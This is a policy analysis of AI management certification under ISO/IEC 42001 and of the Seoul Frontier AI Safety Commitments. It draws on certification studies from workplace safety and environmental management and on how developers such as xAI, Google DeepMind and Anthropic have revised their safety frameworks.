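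The procedure is limited because only a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, triggers it. If a team runs a test as planned, the test shows that a model gives usable help with a dangerous task, and an authorised manager accepts the risk, an auditor may find no nonconformity. And if staff keep problems to themselves, the firm will have few failures to record, so its records will look good.

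### The control on reporting concerns

Control A.3.3 requires a firm to "define and put in place a process to report concerns" about its role with respect to an AI system throughout the system's life cycle. Marlow meets this process requirement.

The guidance in Annex B goes much further. It recommends a reporting channel that:

- offers confidentiality, anonymity or both
- is open to contractors as well as employees
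- has qualified staff with the power to investigate and resolve concerns
- escalates reports to management in good time
- gives "effective protection from reprisals" to those who report and those who investigate.

This guidance is more specific than the NIST Playbook's suggestion to protect whistleblowers, but it uses "should" rather than "shall". A firm has to consider the guidance but does not have to justify leaving any of it out.

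The policy that Calder and Marlow share already includes most of these features. The companies differ in whether their protection from reprisals is effective. The guidance's example of such protection, anonymous and confidential reporting, is unhelpful here because Marlow already offers it. A determined auditor would compare the names of people who filed reports with the promotion lists, but the reporting officer could properly refuse to hand over confidential names. The auditor could still ask how many reports had changed a decision and talk to staff in private, but the control leaves both to the auditor's initiative.

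### How a firm gets a certificate

ISO neither inspects firms nor awards certificates. Private certification bodies do both, as clients' paid auditors.

The firm first sets the scope of its AI management system, meaning the products, teams and activities it covers. The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditor reviews documents, such as the policy, the risk assessments and the Statement of Applicability. In stage 2 the auditor compares a sample of records and staff accounts with what the documents prescribe. If the results satisfy the certification body, it issues the certificate. Surveillance audits follow, and later a recertification audit. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or reduce its scope.

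Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited Schellman, which audited Anthropic and IBM. In Britain, the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution in January 2026, as Anda Bologa reports for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), was published in July 2025 and adds to older general rules for auditing management systems. A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". It may point out opportunities for improvement as long as it doesn't recommend a specific solution. The certifier must define the competence required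 for each certification task, and its audit team must have technical knowledge of AI. The certifier must also have insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its clients' turnover, which gives it a financial reason to be careful.

These rules remove some obvious conflicts of interest, but the firm still chooses and pays its auditor. They also came too late for the earliest certificates, such as the one Anthropic received in January 2025. An annex covers how long an audit should take. Judging by the headings in ISO/IEC's final draft, the calculation involves the number of people who work on AI life cycle processes. Auditors may do part of the work remotely, which suits reviewing documents better than talking privately with nervous staff.

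An unsound culture could come to light at any step, but at each one a competent compliance team has a way through.

| Step | What could expose an unsound culture | How the firm could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | A customer notices that the certificate omits the development of new models | The firm certifies one product and keeps the riskiest release decisions outside the scope |
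| Statement of Applicability | The auditor challenges the exclusion of the reporting control | The firm includes the control and meets it with a written process |
| Stage 1 | Documents are missing or contradict each other | The compliance team writes them carefully |
| Stage 2 | A sampled release broke the firm's own criteria, or staff describe a different practice from the manual | Every sampled release has the right signature, and staff can recite the policy |
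| Surveillance | A failure returns after the firm recorded it as fixed | Staff have stopped reporting, so the firm has little to record |

Stage 2 of the audit offers the best chance of observing safety culture, because the auditor examines past decisions and meets people outside the compliance team. But the auditor's job is still to compare practice with requirements. At Marlow, an engineer might mention the missed promotions during an interview about something else, and the auditor would then have to decide which requirement, if any, those missed promotions violate.

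### Who holds certificates, and for what

Bologa writes that AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark". She writes that the certificate confirms that its holder has a process for managing AI risks, but does not guarantee that Anthropic's Claude cannot be misused or that Google's Gemini is free from bias.

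The certificates vary in scope, and most cover products. Google Cloud lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as covered. Microsoft has a certificate for Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, its service for supplying AI models to customers. Mastermind, a certifier accredited by the International Accreditation Service, issued that certificate. A separate announcement, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025), covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. According to Bologa, AWS has certification for parts of its AI operations.

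These scopes make sense for customers, who are buying a product, but they do not cover everything needed to judge a developer's safety culture. Google's scope, for example, lists products and does not mention the training of new models, which its Google DeepMind division does. A certificate for the Gemini app does not establish that an auditor examined how DeepMind researchers raise concerns about a model still in training.

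Anthropic (2025) describes the certificate's scope more broadly, as "our AI management system", without naming products. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public register entry, gives no scope. Anthropic publishes the certificate through its Trust Center, where customers can check it. The company's announcement presents the certificate as independent validation that it has a "comprehensive framework" for managing risk, which is close to what an auditor checks. The company also hopes the certificate will give further assurance of its "strong commitment to AI safety", but an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can say much less about that commitment.

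It is unclear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Bologa includes the company, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows which audits cover each product and has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four ISO certifications for security and privacy, but not this one. Microsoft's certificate covers OpenAI models that run on Azure, but it applies to Microsoft's management system. Until OpenAI produces a certificate with a stated scope, customers should not assume it has one.

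IBM gives the most detail about the audit. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, by Gauthier and Leist, reports that the process took under three months and ended with no nonconformities. It attributes this to IBM's mature AI governance. That may be right, since large companies with long experience of audits tend to have their records in order, but undemanding requirements would produce the same result. Three months is also too short to observe much of a culture directly. To learn whether people who raise concerns get promoted, an auditor would need records from several promotion rounds.

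A perfect score would mean more if the public knew how often firms fail, but firms do not announce failed audits. The tone of IBM's announcement also gives little confidence that Schellman, the certifier, is independent of its client. It quotes Schellman's chief executive as "proud to be IBM's partner on this journey". Such lines are routine in press releases and are not evidence that the audit was lax, but they do show that the certifier benefits from its client's good news.

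Firms seek certification in large part for its commercial value. The AI Standards Hub's *Lessons from businesses on enabling responsible use of AI systems* reports that businesses that adopted the standard expect it to help them demonstrate responsible AI work to partners and customers, though they also value it for making staff aware of their responsibilities. Careless firms have the same commercial reason to seek a certificate as careful ones.

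### Conformity and maturity in CEDAR-42001

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) tried to measure both whether an organization meets a requirement and how well. They work on AI that controls machines, such as robots and driverless cars. Their method starts from an ordinary audit, for which they divided clauses 4 to 10 into 159 questions, each covering one obligation. They also wrote 26 rules that turn an assessor's answers into findings, from conformity to major nonconformity.

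A second stage keeps those findings and adds a diagnosis. The assessor scores each practice from 0 to 4 on five dimensions: whether records support it, whether the firm carries it out consistently, monitors it, and improves it, and whether it connects with related parts of the system. The method then compares the result with the maturity level the risk calls for and recommends an action.

Surve and colleagues tried this on Meridian Robotics, a fictional maker of mobile robots for which they wrote a full set of documents. Meridian has good emergency stops and follows up safety-related near misses, but it does not monitor how its AI models perform in service and has no defined procedures for human oversight. Its Statement of Applicability records controls as implemented without evidence that anyone operates them. It also leaves the network that carries stop commands to the robots outside the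 scope of its management system.

Of the 159 findings, 143 (89.9%) were conforming. Only 49 of those (34.3%) qualified as "high assurance", which requires an average of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and connection with related parts. The average scores were 2.78 for records and 2.72 for carrying practices out, but only 1.86 for monitoring. On paper, Meridian appears to write its rules down and mostly follow them, but seldom check whether they work.

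The researchers invented the firm, the scoring scale and the cut-off, so these percentages are not estimates for real companies. Under four other definitions of high assurance, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%, so the gap does not depend on one threshold. But every definition used the same underlying scores, and the researchers have not tested whether independent assessors would agree on them. The ordinary audit also did better than the headline figure suggests, because it found seven major nonconformities. A real auditor should withhold the certificate until the firm corrected them. Meridian does illustrate that a list of conforming findings can include both strong practices and barely adequate ones, and a certificate contains even less detail than the list.

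Surve and colleagues also applied the method to an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over as programmed with the pedestrian still underneath. Investigators later found deficiencies in how the company communicated and reported the incident. The researchers coded the public record against their 159 questions and traced the concerns to several sources, including perception software that lost track of the pedestrian, control software that moved the taxi, remote staff who could not intervene in time, and inadequate escalation and disclosure by management.

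Cruise held no certificate in this exercise, and the researchers knew the outcome before they scored the case, so it does not show that an audit would have prevented the accident. They also judge disclosure more strictly than the standard requires. They record a major nonconformity under clause 7.4, on communication, which requires a firm to determine what it will communicate, when, with whom and how. The clause does not require candor, so a company that had decided in advance to tell regulators little could argue that it conformed.

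The most useful result from the Cruise case is that the researchers could answer only 51 of the 159 questions from public sources. They had no basis for a finding on the other 108, about two thirds of the standard's obligations, even though the accident had led to several official inquiries and a long report by outside lawyers.

### What an auditor can see

Those 108 questions are the best argument for certification. An auditor inside the company can read internal audit reports, management review minutes, records of who accepted which risk and the history of corrective actions, which journalists, customers and academics can almost never see. The auditor also comes back, which gives the firm a reason to keep honest records between visits.

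Sampling can make this access powerful. Suppose that Marlow shipped 20 releases last year and that four of them broke its own release criteria. An auditor who picks five releases at random misses all four with probability

(16/20) × (15/19) × (14/18) × (13/17) × (12/16) ≈ 0.28

and so has a 72% chance of catching at least one. With a sample of two, the chance falls to 37%. If every unsound developer resembles Marlow, the auditor looks at five releases, and 95% of sound developers come through without a finding, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95 divided by 0.28, or about 3.4. A pass then raises a reader's confidence that a developer is sound from 50% to 77%, compared with 54% for the written reporting policy. The rates are illustrative, but they show why an audit of real decisions can be worth much more than a review of documents.

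The result depends on Marlow's criteria being strict enough for Marlow to break them. Marlow could loosen them or let a vice-president approve exceptions. The guidance in Annex B recommends that an AI policy include a process for "handling deviations and exceptions". After either change, none of the 20 releases violates a rule, and Marlow passes every time. Calder still occasionally breaks its own demanding criteria. If 95% of sound developers pass and all the unsound ones do, a pass is very weak evidence that a developer is unsound. Developers have a reason to write easy rules if they are audited against rules they wrote themselves, and only an auditor willing to challenge those rules can offset this incentive.

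For this reason the audit report is more useful to an outsider than the certificate. The report can show which decisions the auditor sampled, what criteria applied and what went wrong, while the certificate records only that the firm passed. Insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a client, seem to want this detail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers ask about a policyholder's governance practices and use its audit report where one is available. It also calls for more prescriptive standards for AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) and for tests of the systems themselves. Microsoft already offers customers both its certificate and a report through its Service Trust Portal.

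## Whether certified firms were safer in older industries

ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, so there is little record of how certified firms behave compared with others. Similar standards for workplace health and safety (formerly OHSAS 18001), environmental management (ISO 14001) and quality (ISO 9001) have a much longer record. Like ISO/IEC 42001, they concern how a firm manages an area more than the results it achieves, and outside auditors certify firms against them. Governments count injuries and track pollution, so researchers can measure whether certified firms do better.

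Certified firms may be safer because firms that are already safer are more likely to seek a certificate (a selection effect) or because certification makes firms safer (a treatment effect). Either effect makes the certificate useful to a customer choosing a supplier. A regulator who wants to make certification compulsory needs to know which effect is present, because requiring every firm to certify would remove a selection effect. A treatment effect might remain, but customers could no longer use the certificate to choose between firms.

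### Workplace injuries

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found both effects for OHSAS 18001. They combined certification records from some of the world's largest certifiers, covering 1995 to 2016, with US government injury data for individual workplaces. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), each additional injury or illness case was associated with a 21% lower probability of adopting a certified system in the next two years.

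To estimate the effect of certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. For example, if a certified workplace went from 10 cases a year to 7.2 while its match went from 10 to 9, the estimated effect of certification would be a 20% reduction, from 9 to 7.2. The researchers estimated a reduction of 20% for all cases and 24% for cases in which the worker had to change jobs or restrict their duties. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* puts the number of certified workplaces at roughly 300.

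Bureau Veritas and BSI sell certification, and certifiers supplied part of the data, but the injury figures came from a government survey. Matching is a bigger concern because it can only account for what researchers can measure. A new plant manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and also replace the dangerous machines, and researchers using this method would then attribute the manager's improvements to certification.

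A larger Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), found no effect from certification. It compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was nearly the same, 15% lower, three years after. The adopters may have been safer all along, or they may have improved while preparing for the audit. Either way, the certificate was informative because its holders had fewer severe accidents.

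A 14% difference in accidents is weaker evidence about any one workplace when accident rates vary more between workplaces. Suppose that half of uncertified workplaces are safe and the other half are unsafe, with twice as many accidents. For certified workplaces to average 14% fewer accidents, about 71% of them must be safe, so a certificate would raise a reader's confidence that a workplace is safe from 50% to 71%. If unsafe workplaces instead have five times as many accidents, only about 60% of certified workplaces must be safe. Both figures are higher than the 54% from the written reporting policy in the earlier example, but well below the 87.5% from evidence that staff reports had delayed or changed releases.

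Results from Spain were less favorable to certification. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, used a government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 at other firms. After adjusting for industry and size, certification was still linked to fewer minor accidents, but very weakly, and on its own explained about 0.1% of the variation between firms. Certification was also more common in industries with more accidents, perhaps because firms in dangerous industries are under more pressure to show that they take safety seriously. It is therefore a misleading way to judge which of two firms in different industries is safer.

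The Spanish data rely on managers' own reports of whether their firm held a certificate, which the researchers checked against other sources only where possible. More than a third of the firms claimed to have one, which seems high given that most had fewer than 50 employees.

### Pollution and quality

Certification can also improve firms considerably while giving outsiders little information. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 US plants subject to clean air rules, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by December 2001. Under ISO 14001, firms commit to better compliance with the law but do not have to demonstrate it. Potoski and Prakash therefore looked at how much of 2000 and 2001 each plant spent out of compliance, according to regulators. After adjusting for each plant's earlier record, size, industry and inspections, and for the factors that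 lead plants to seek certification, they estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

But the reported averages for the two groups are much closer, at 11.4% of the time for certified plants and 12.5% for the others, a difference of about four days a year. The 25-day figure is an estimate of how much certification improved a plant's own record, while the four-day figure is the difference between certified plants and other plants, which is the comparison a customer would make. If both figures are right, the plants that joined would have had worse records than the others without certification, and certification made their records slightly better than the others'.

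The pattern of which plants joined is partly consistent with this. Plants that were out of compliance about half the time were the most likely to join, at a predicted probability of 1.8%, against about 1% for plants that always or never complied. The 25-day estimate is less certain than the averages because it relies on a statistical model of why plants join. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a related study of over 3,000 plants, found that certified plants also reduced their emissions more than others did.

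Research on ISO 9001 can show whether a management standard improves safety when safety is not its purpose. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with similar firms in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but total injury costs did not. Part of the fall in injury rates may have been a return to normal, because one measure in the paper's online appendix shows that injuries had been rising at future adopters, compared with their matches, in the years before adoption.

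| Study | Certified group | Before certification | Estimated effect of certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | About 300 US workplaces | Fewer injuries than comparable workplaces | 20% fewer injury and illness cases |
| Dyreborg and colleagues | 805 Danish workplaces | 14% fewer severe accidents | No further reduction |
| Potoski and Prakash | 151 US plants | Plants with middling compliance records most likely to join | About 25 fewer days a year out of compliance |
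| Levine and Toffel | Nearly 500 Californian firms | Similar to their matches, by design | Slightly fewer injuries, no fall in injury costs |

The Spanish study is not in the table because it compared firms at a single point in time, so it could not show whether certification made firms safer or safer firms were more likely to get certified.

### Certification without daily practice

These averages combine firms that use their management system with firms that keep it mostly for the auditor. Researchers call the second pattern decoupling. *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) cites earlier findings that companies had adopted long-term incentive programmes on paper without using them. Audits reduce this risk for management standards, but a firm can still change its practices after the auditor leaves.

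Plants that implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental performance than uncertified plants, but certified plants that implemented it poorly did not. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues note that many studies of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 found similar differences, and that the involvement of managers and employees was especially important. They suspect that many firms also adopted OHSAS 18001 mostly symbolically, though their survey did not measure how firms used it.

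The invented developers Calder and Marlow could both hold certificates and fall on opposite sides of this divide. A customer would have to ask how each one uses the standard, for example what its managers changed after the last internal audit.

### How a vague standard can still separate firms

A certificate can be informative even when its clauses are vague, provided that it is harder for bad firms to get. King and colleagues borrow the economist Michael Spence's argument about college diplomas. Even if college taught nothing, a diploma would identify productive workers if getting one cost them less effort than it cost others, and if the higher wage justified the cost only for them. For a management standard, this means:

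cost to a sound firm < benefit of the certificate < cost to an unsound firm

Suppose certification costs a sound firm $200,000 and an unsound one $800,000, because the unsound firm has to repair its neglected procedures first. If the certificate brings in $500,000 of business, only the sound firm will want it. If a large customer then requires the certificate and the benefit rises to $5 million, both firms will get one, and the certificate will no longer distinguish them.

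ISO 14001 partly met the first half of the condition. Potoski and Prakash cite initial costs of $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, and an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told them that large facilities spent about $1 million. An audit could also uncover legal violations that regulators might punish, so a plant that was breaking the law risked more by being audited. Customer pressure worked against the second half, since some customers, such as Ford, required their suppliers to get certified. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that if every firm joined, membership would do little to distinguish the environmentally progressive ones.

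For a frontier developer, the fees and staff time are small compared with the cost of training a model, and large customers make certification valuable. It is also doubtful that certification is a greater burden for an unsound developer than for a sound one. Marlow already has the same documents as Calder, so it would pay about the same for its certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would burden Marlow more only if it forced the company to change something it wanted to keep, such as its managers' freedom to pass over people who report problems.

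Audits may also improve a firm by finding problems. Potoski and Prakash suggest that a management system reduces violations caused by ignorance of the rules, because it makes staff look for causes, and that outside audits discourage deliberate violations. The managers and regulators they interviewed repeatedly credited the audits with preventing deliberate shirking. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues, however, describe external audits as "often ambiguous and unreliable". Both views are judgements about auditors, not measurements of what they catch. King and colleagues point to accounting scandals as evidence that third-party certification does not guarantee honesty. Certifiers also have a reason to be less thorough when their clients pay them, as they do under ISO/IEC 42001.

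### What carries over to AI developers

The argument about ignorance probably applies best to AI developers. They too can miss a risk because nobody assigned the test or because one team did not know what another had found. Clear responsibilities and a corrective action procedure should help prevent this in any industry. They are less likely to help when managers know about a dangerous test result and release the model anyway.

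The older standards also worked alongside binding rules. For decades, US environmental law had required firms to install particular technologies or keep emissions within limits, but had mostly left their internal management unregulated (Coglianese and Nash, 2006). ISO 14001 added a management system to plants that already had limits to meet and inspectors to enforce them. Potoski and Prakash found that plants with more inspections were more likely to join, and they do not claim that the standard would work as well under weaker regulation. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so meeting them more consistently does not necessarily make anyone safer.

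Measurement is a harder problem. The Spanish firms had about 59 minor accidents per 1,000 employees but only 0.245 fatal ones. Certified firms averaged 0.586 deaths per 1,000 employees, nearly 13 times the rate at other firms. Certification may do nothing about the worst hazards, but the gap may also come from how the average was calculated. The researchers averaged the rates of individual firms, so one death at a firm with ten employees counts as 100 per 1,000. Eleven such deaths among the 1,898 certified firms would produce nearly the whole average.

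Catastrophic AI failures are rarer still, and a study that waited for enough of them to compare developers would come far too late. Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, but Marlow would look safer than Calder because few people at Marlow report anything now. Injury counts can also make firms that underreport look safer, though an injury is harder to hide than a worrying test result.

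There are also too few frontier developers for this kind of research. Even with 805 certified workplaces, Dyreborg and colleagues could say only that the initial difference in severe accidents was probably between 2% and 24%. Suppose three of six developers are certified, and researchers somehow know that exactly three are sound. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so certificates handed out at random would go to exactly the three sound ones 5% of the time. That match would be the clearest possible result, and misclassifying one developer would break it. If five of the six were certified, the clearest possible result would be that the uncertified one was unsound, which would happen by chance half the time.

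Regulators could learn more by following each developer over time, but they would have to check between audits as well as during them. King and colleagues give the example of Ford, which could not see whether its supplier Bridgestone-Firestone was maintaining the controls that kept its tyres from failing. Quality management broke down during a strike at one plant, and the faulty tyres made there led to severe losses for both companies. At an AI developer, a similar breakdown could happen in the weeks before a rushed release and end before the auditor returned.

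## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Management system standards let a firm decide which risks it will accept, and they offer little guidance on the hardest decision at a frontier developer, whether to hold back a finished model. Signatories to the Seoul commitments, by contrast, promise that in extreme cases they will not build or release a model at all. Keeping this promise would be expensive, so it could reveal a good deal about a developer's culture if outsiders can tell when the promise applies.

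### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the commitments in May 2024. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and also Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and tracks developers' safety policies.

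AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings called outcomes. Companies are to manage the risks of their models effectively (paragraphs I to V), be accountable for developing and deploying them safely (VI), and be suitably open with outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII). To demonstrate this, each company agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the AI summit in France in February 2025.

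Paragraphs II to IV contain the central mechanism. A company first sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It then checks whether its models have reached or are approaching those thresholds, and explains how its safeguards will keep the risk below them. The company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below the thresholds.

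| Paragraph | What the company promises | Type of requirement | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Process | Which tests to run and how thoroughly |
| II | To set thresholds and check models against them | Process, with content to follow | Where the thresholds lie and which risks are "severe" |
| III | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards | Process, with content to follow | Which safeguards are adequate |
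| IV | To stop if risk cannot be kept below the thresholds | Result, at a level to follow | How much risk remains after safeguards |
| V | To keep investing in risk assessment and safeguards | Process | How much to invest |
| VI | To adhere to I–V and set up internal governance | Process | Which roles to create and what resources are "sufficient" |
| VII | To report publicly on implementation | Process | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
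| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Process | Whether outsiders take part |

Paragraph IV is the only one of the eight that requires a result, and each company sets the threshold for that result under paragraph II. Under the commitments, companies should seek input on thresholds from trusted actors such as their home governments, explain how they chose them and give examples of intolerable situations. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, according to a closing note. But a company could follow all of this guidance and still set its threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

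Governments had planned to narrow this discretion. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that on the summit's last day, 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared risk thresholds before the French summit. But political attention had shifted by then, and Wilhelm (2025) notes in *AI Policy Corner* that speakers in Paris emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks. Developers were still writing their own thresholds in July 2026, when Anthropic revised one of its own for the third time that year.

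As under ISO/IEC 42001, the company writes the criteria by which others will judge it, but the Seoul commitments provide no auditor and name nobody else to decide whether a company has kept its promises. A company that lets no outsider check its adherence can comply with paragraph VIII by stating that it allows no such checks.

### Accountability without staff

Paragraph VI is the commitment closest to safety culture. In it, companies commit to adhering to the first five paragraphs, including by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". They also commit to developing internal accountability and governance frameworks and reviewing them continuously.

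These are sensible things to ask for, because a safety team without computing power can't test a model properly and a threshold that nobody is assigned to monitor is of little use. But the paragraph covers the organisation's structure, not how people behave in it. Calder and Marlow, the two invented developers with identical reporting policies, could both name an officer, give the officer a budget and review the arrangement every year. The word "sufficient" might have distinguished them if the text had included a measure, such as the share of evaluation requests that a developer turned down for lack of staff.

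The commitments don't address whether employees raise problems or what happens to them when they do. Two of the good practices listed in the preamble are related. Companies agree to invest in "insider threat safeguards", which guard against employees who might steal a model, and to encourage outsiders to find and report faults. The text thus gives an outside researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw some standing that it doesn't give a company's own evaluators.

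### What an outsider can check

An outsider can give a definite answer to one question about every signatory, which is whether it published a framework and when. By late 2025, twelve companies had done so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the same twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* accounts for all twenty signatories:

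| Record in late 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

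The count was still twelve in early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June, found that Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one. More than a year after the deadline, at least two signatories had not met the easiest commitment to check. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the index's ratings penalise developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That may be a reason for a different framework, but it does not explain having none, since the text Mistral signed makes no exception for open models.

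Even this simple check can be hard to apply. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 20 February 2025, covered only "future models not currently in development". A generous assessor would count it as a framework, but a strict one would object that it didn't apply to anything xAI was then selling or building.

Checking whether a framework contains what the commitments call for takes more reading. METR's comparison from December 2025 found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the others may still comply with paragraph II, because the commitments allow a company to base thresholds on estimates of risk or other factors instead of capabilities. But the promise in paragraph IV covers both developing and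 deploying a model, and half of the frameworks lacked conditions for one or both.

The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, written in response to the announcement, complained that hardly anyone paid attention to what existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. It said people mostly distinguished companies with safety plans from companies without. A customer who judges developers this way is treating a weak clause as if it were a strong one.

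Publishing a framework now reveals even less about a developer's safety culture, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines discourage developers from breaking their promises, but they also give developers a reason to promise less, since one that writes "we may notify the authorities" is much harder to fine than one that writes "we will".

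### Changing the yardstick

The commitments state that a company's approach "may evolve in the future" and that the company will then publicly explain any change and the reasons for it. Outsiders can check whether the company gave this explanation. A change can be legitimate, since a developer that finds a test does not work should replace it. But a developer under commercial pressure can make the same kind of edit and describe it the same way.

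xAI's draft promised an updated version within three months, and the company took six. The draft set out thresholds for test results that "could be used" to manage risk. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* identifies the removal of these thresholds as the biggest difference between the draft and the policy of 20 August 2025. One number did survive, a limit on how often a model may be dishonest on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. xAI accepted anything below one time in two as a sign that the risk of losing control of the model was low enough for release. The post calls this "crazy", and it is hard to see what a model would have to do to fail, short of lying half the time.

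Stelling and colleagues found that the wording had also become weaker. The draft committed xAI to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. The August version dropped the commitment to outside testing, and xAI now "may notify" law enforcement. The researchers found no clear justification for these changes, so xAI seems not to have met the Seoul text's one requirement for revisions.

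xAI has given general reasons for flexibility. In its August policy, xAI (2025) says it will keep adjusting the document as models and their uses develop. A version from December, by xAI (2025), argues that advanced AI is harder to manage than aerospace engineering, partly because models have so many applications. These are fair points about tests and thresholds, but they do not explain why a duty to call the police became optional. The newest version, published on 30 June 2026 by xAI (2026), takes its list of risks from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outsiders now supply at least that part of xAI's yardstick.

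Google DeepMind's changes were more mixed. Version 2.0 of its framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research "substantially", with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Stelling and colleagues note that version 3.0 compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no figure. Version 2.0 also named three internal councils to review decisions, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". This matters for paragraph VI of the Seoul text because outsiders can no longer ask whether a named council met before a release. However, the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company.

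Anthropic has changed its framework most often and explained its changes most fully. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them from 2026. Anthropic publishes its reasons with each revision, and in October 2024 it also reported where it had broken its own rules. In its account of the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) says one round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months because the company thought the shorter interval led to rushed work.

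In that episode, Anthropic missed a deadline and then doubled the time allowed, as a careless firm would. But a careless firm probably wouldn't have looked for its own failures, published them and given a plausible technical reason for the change. A reader who only counted admitted violations would rate Anthropic below a developer that never checked for any.

Frequent revision also makes assessment harder. To judge whether a developer followed its policy when it released a model, assessors need the version in force that day. They also need any earlier version under which the model would have failed, because a developer that changes its threshold a week before a release and then meets it has followed its policy, but a customer would want to know about the change.

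### Anthropic and the pause commitment

The largest revision of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions presented the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not implement those measures. Version 3.0 removed the commitment and divided the policy into two parts. One lists what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The other lists stronger measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone.

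Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the public depends on what all frontier developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while others continued without any, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

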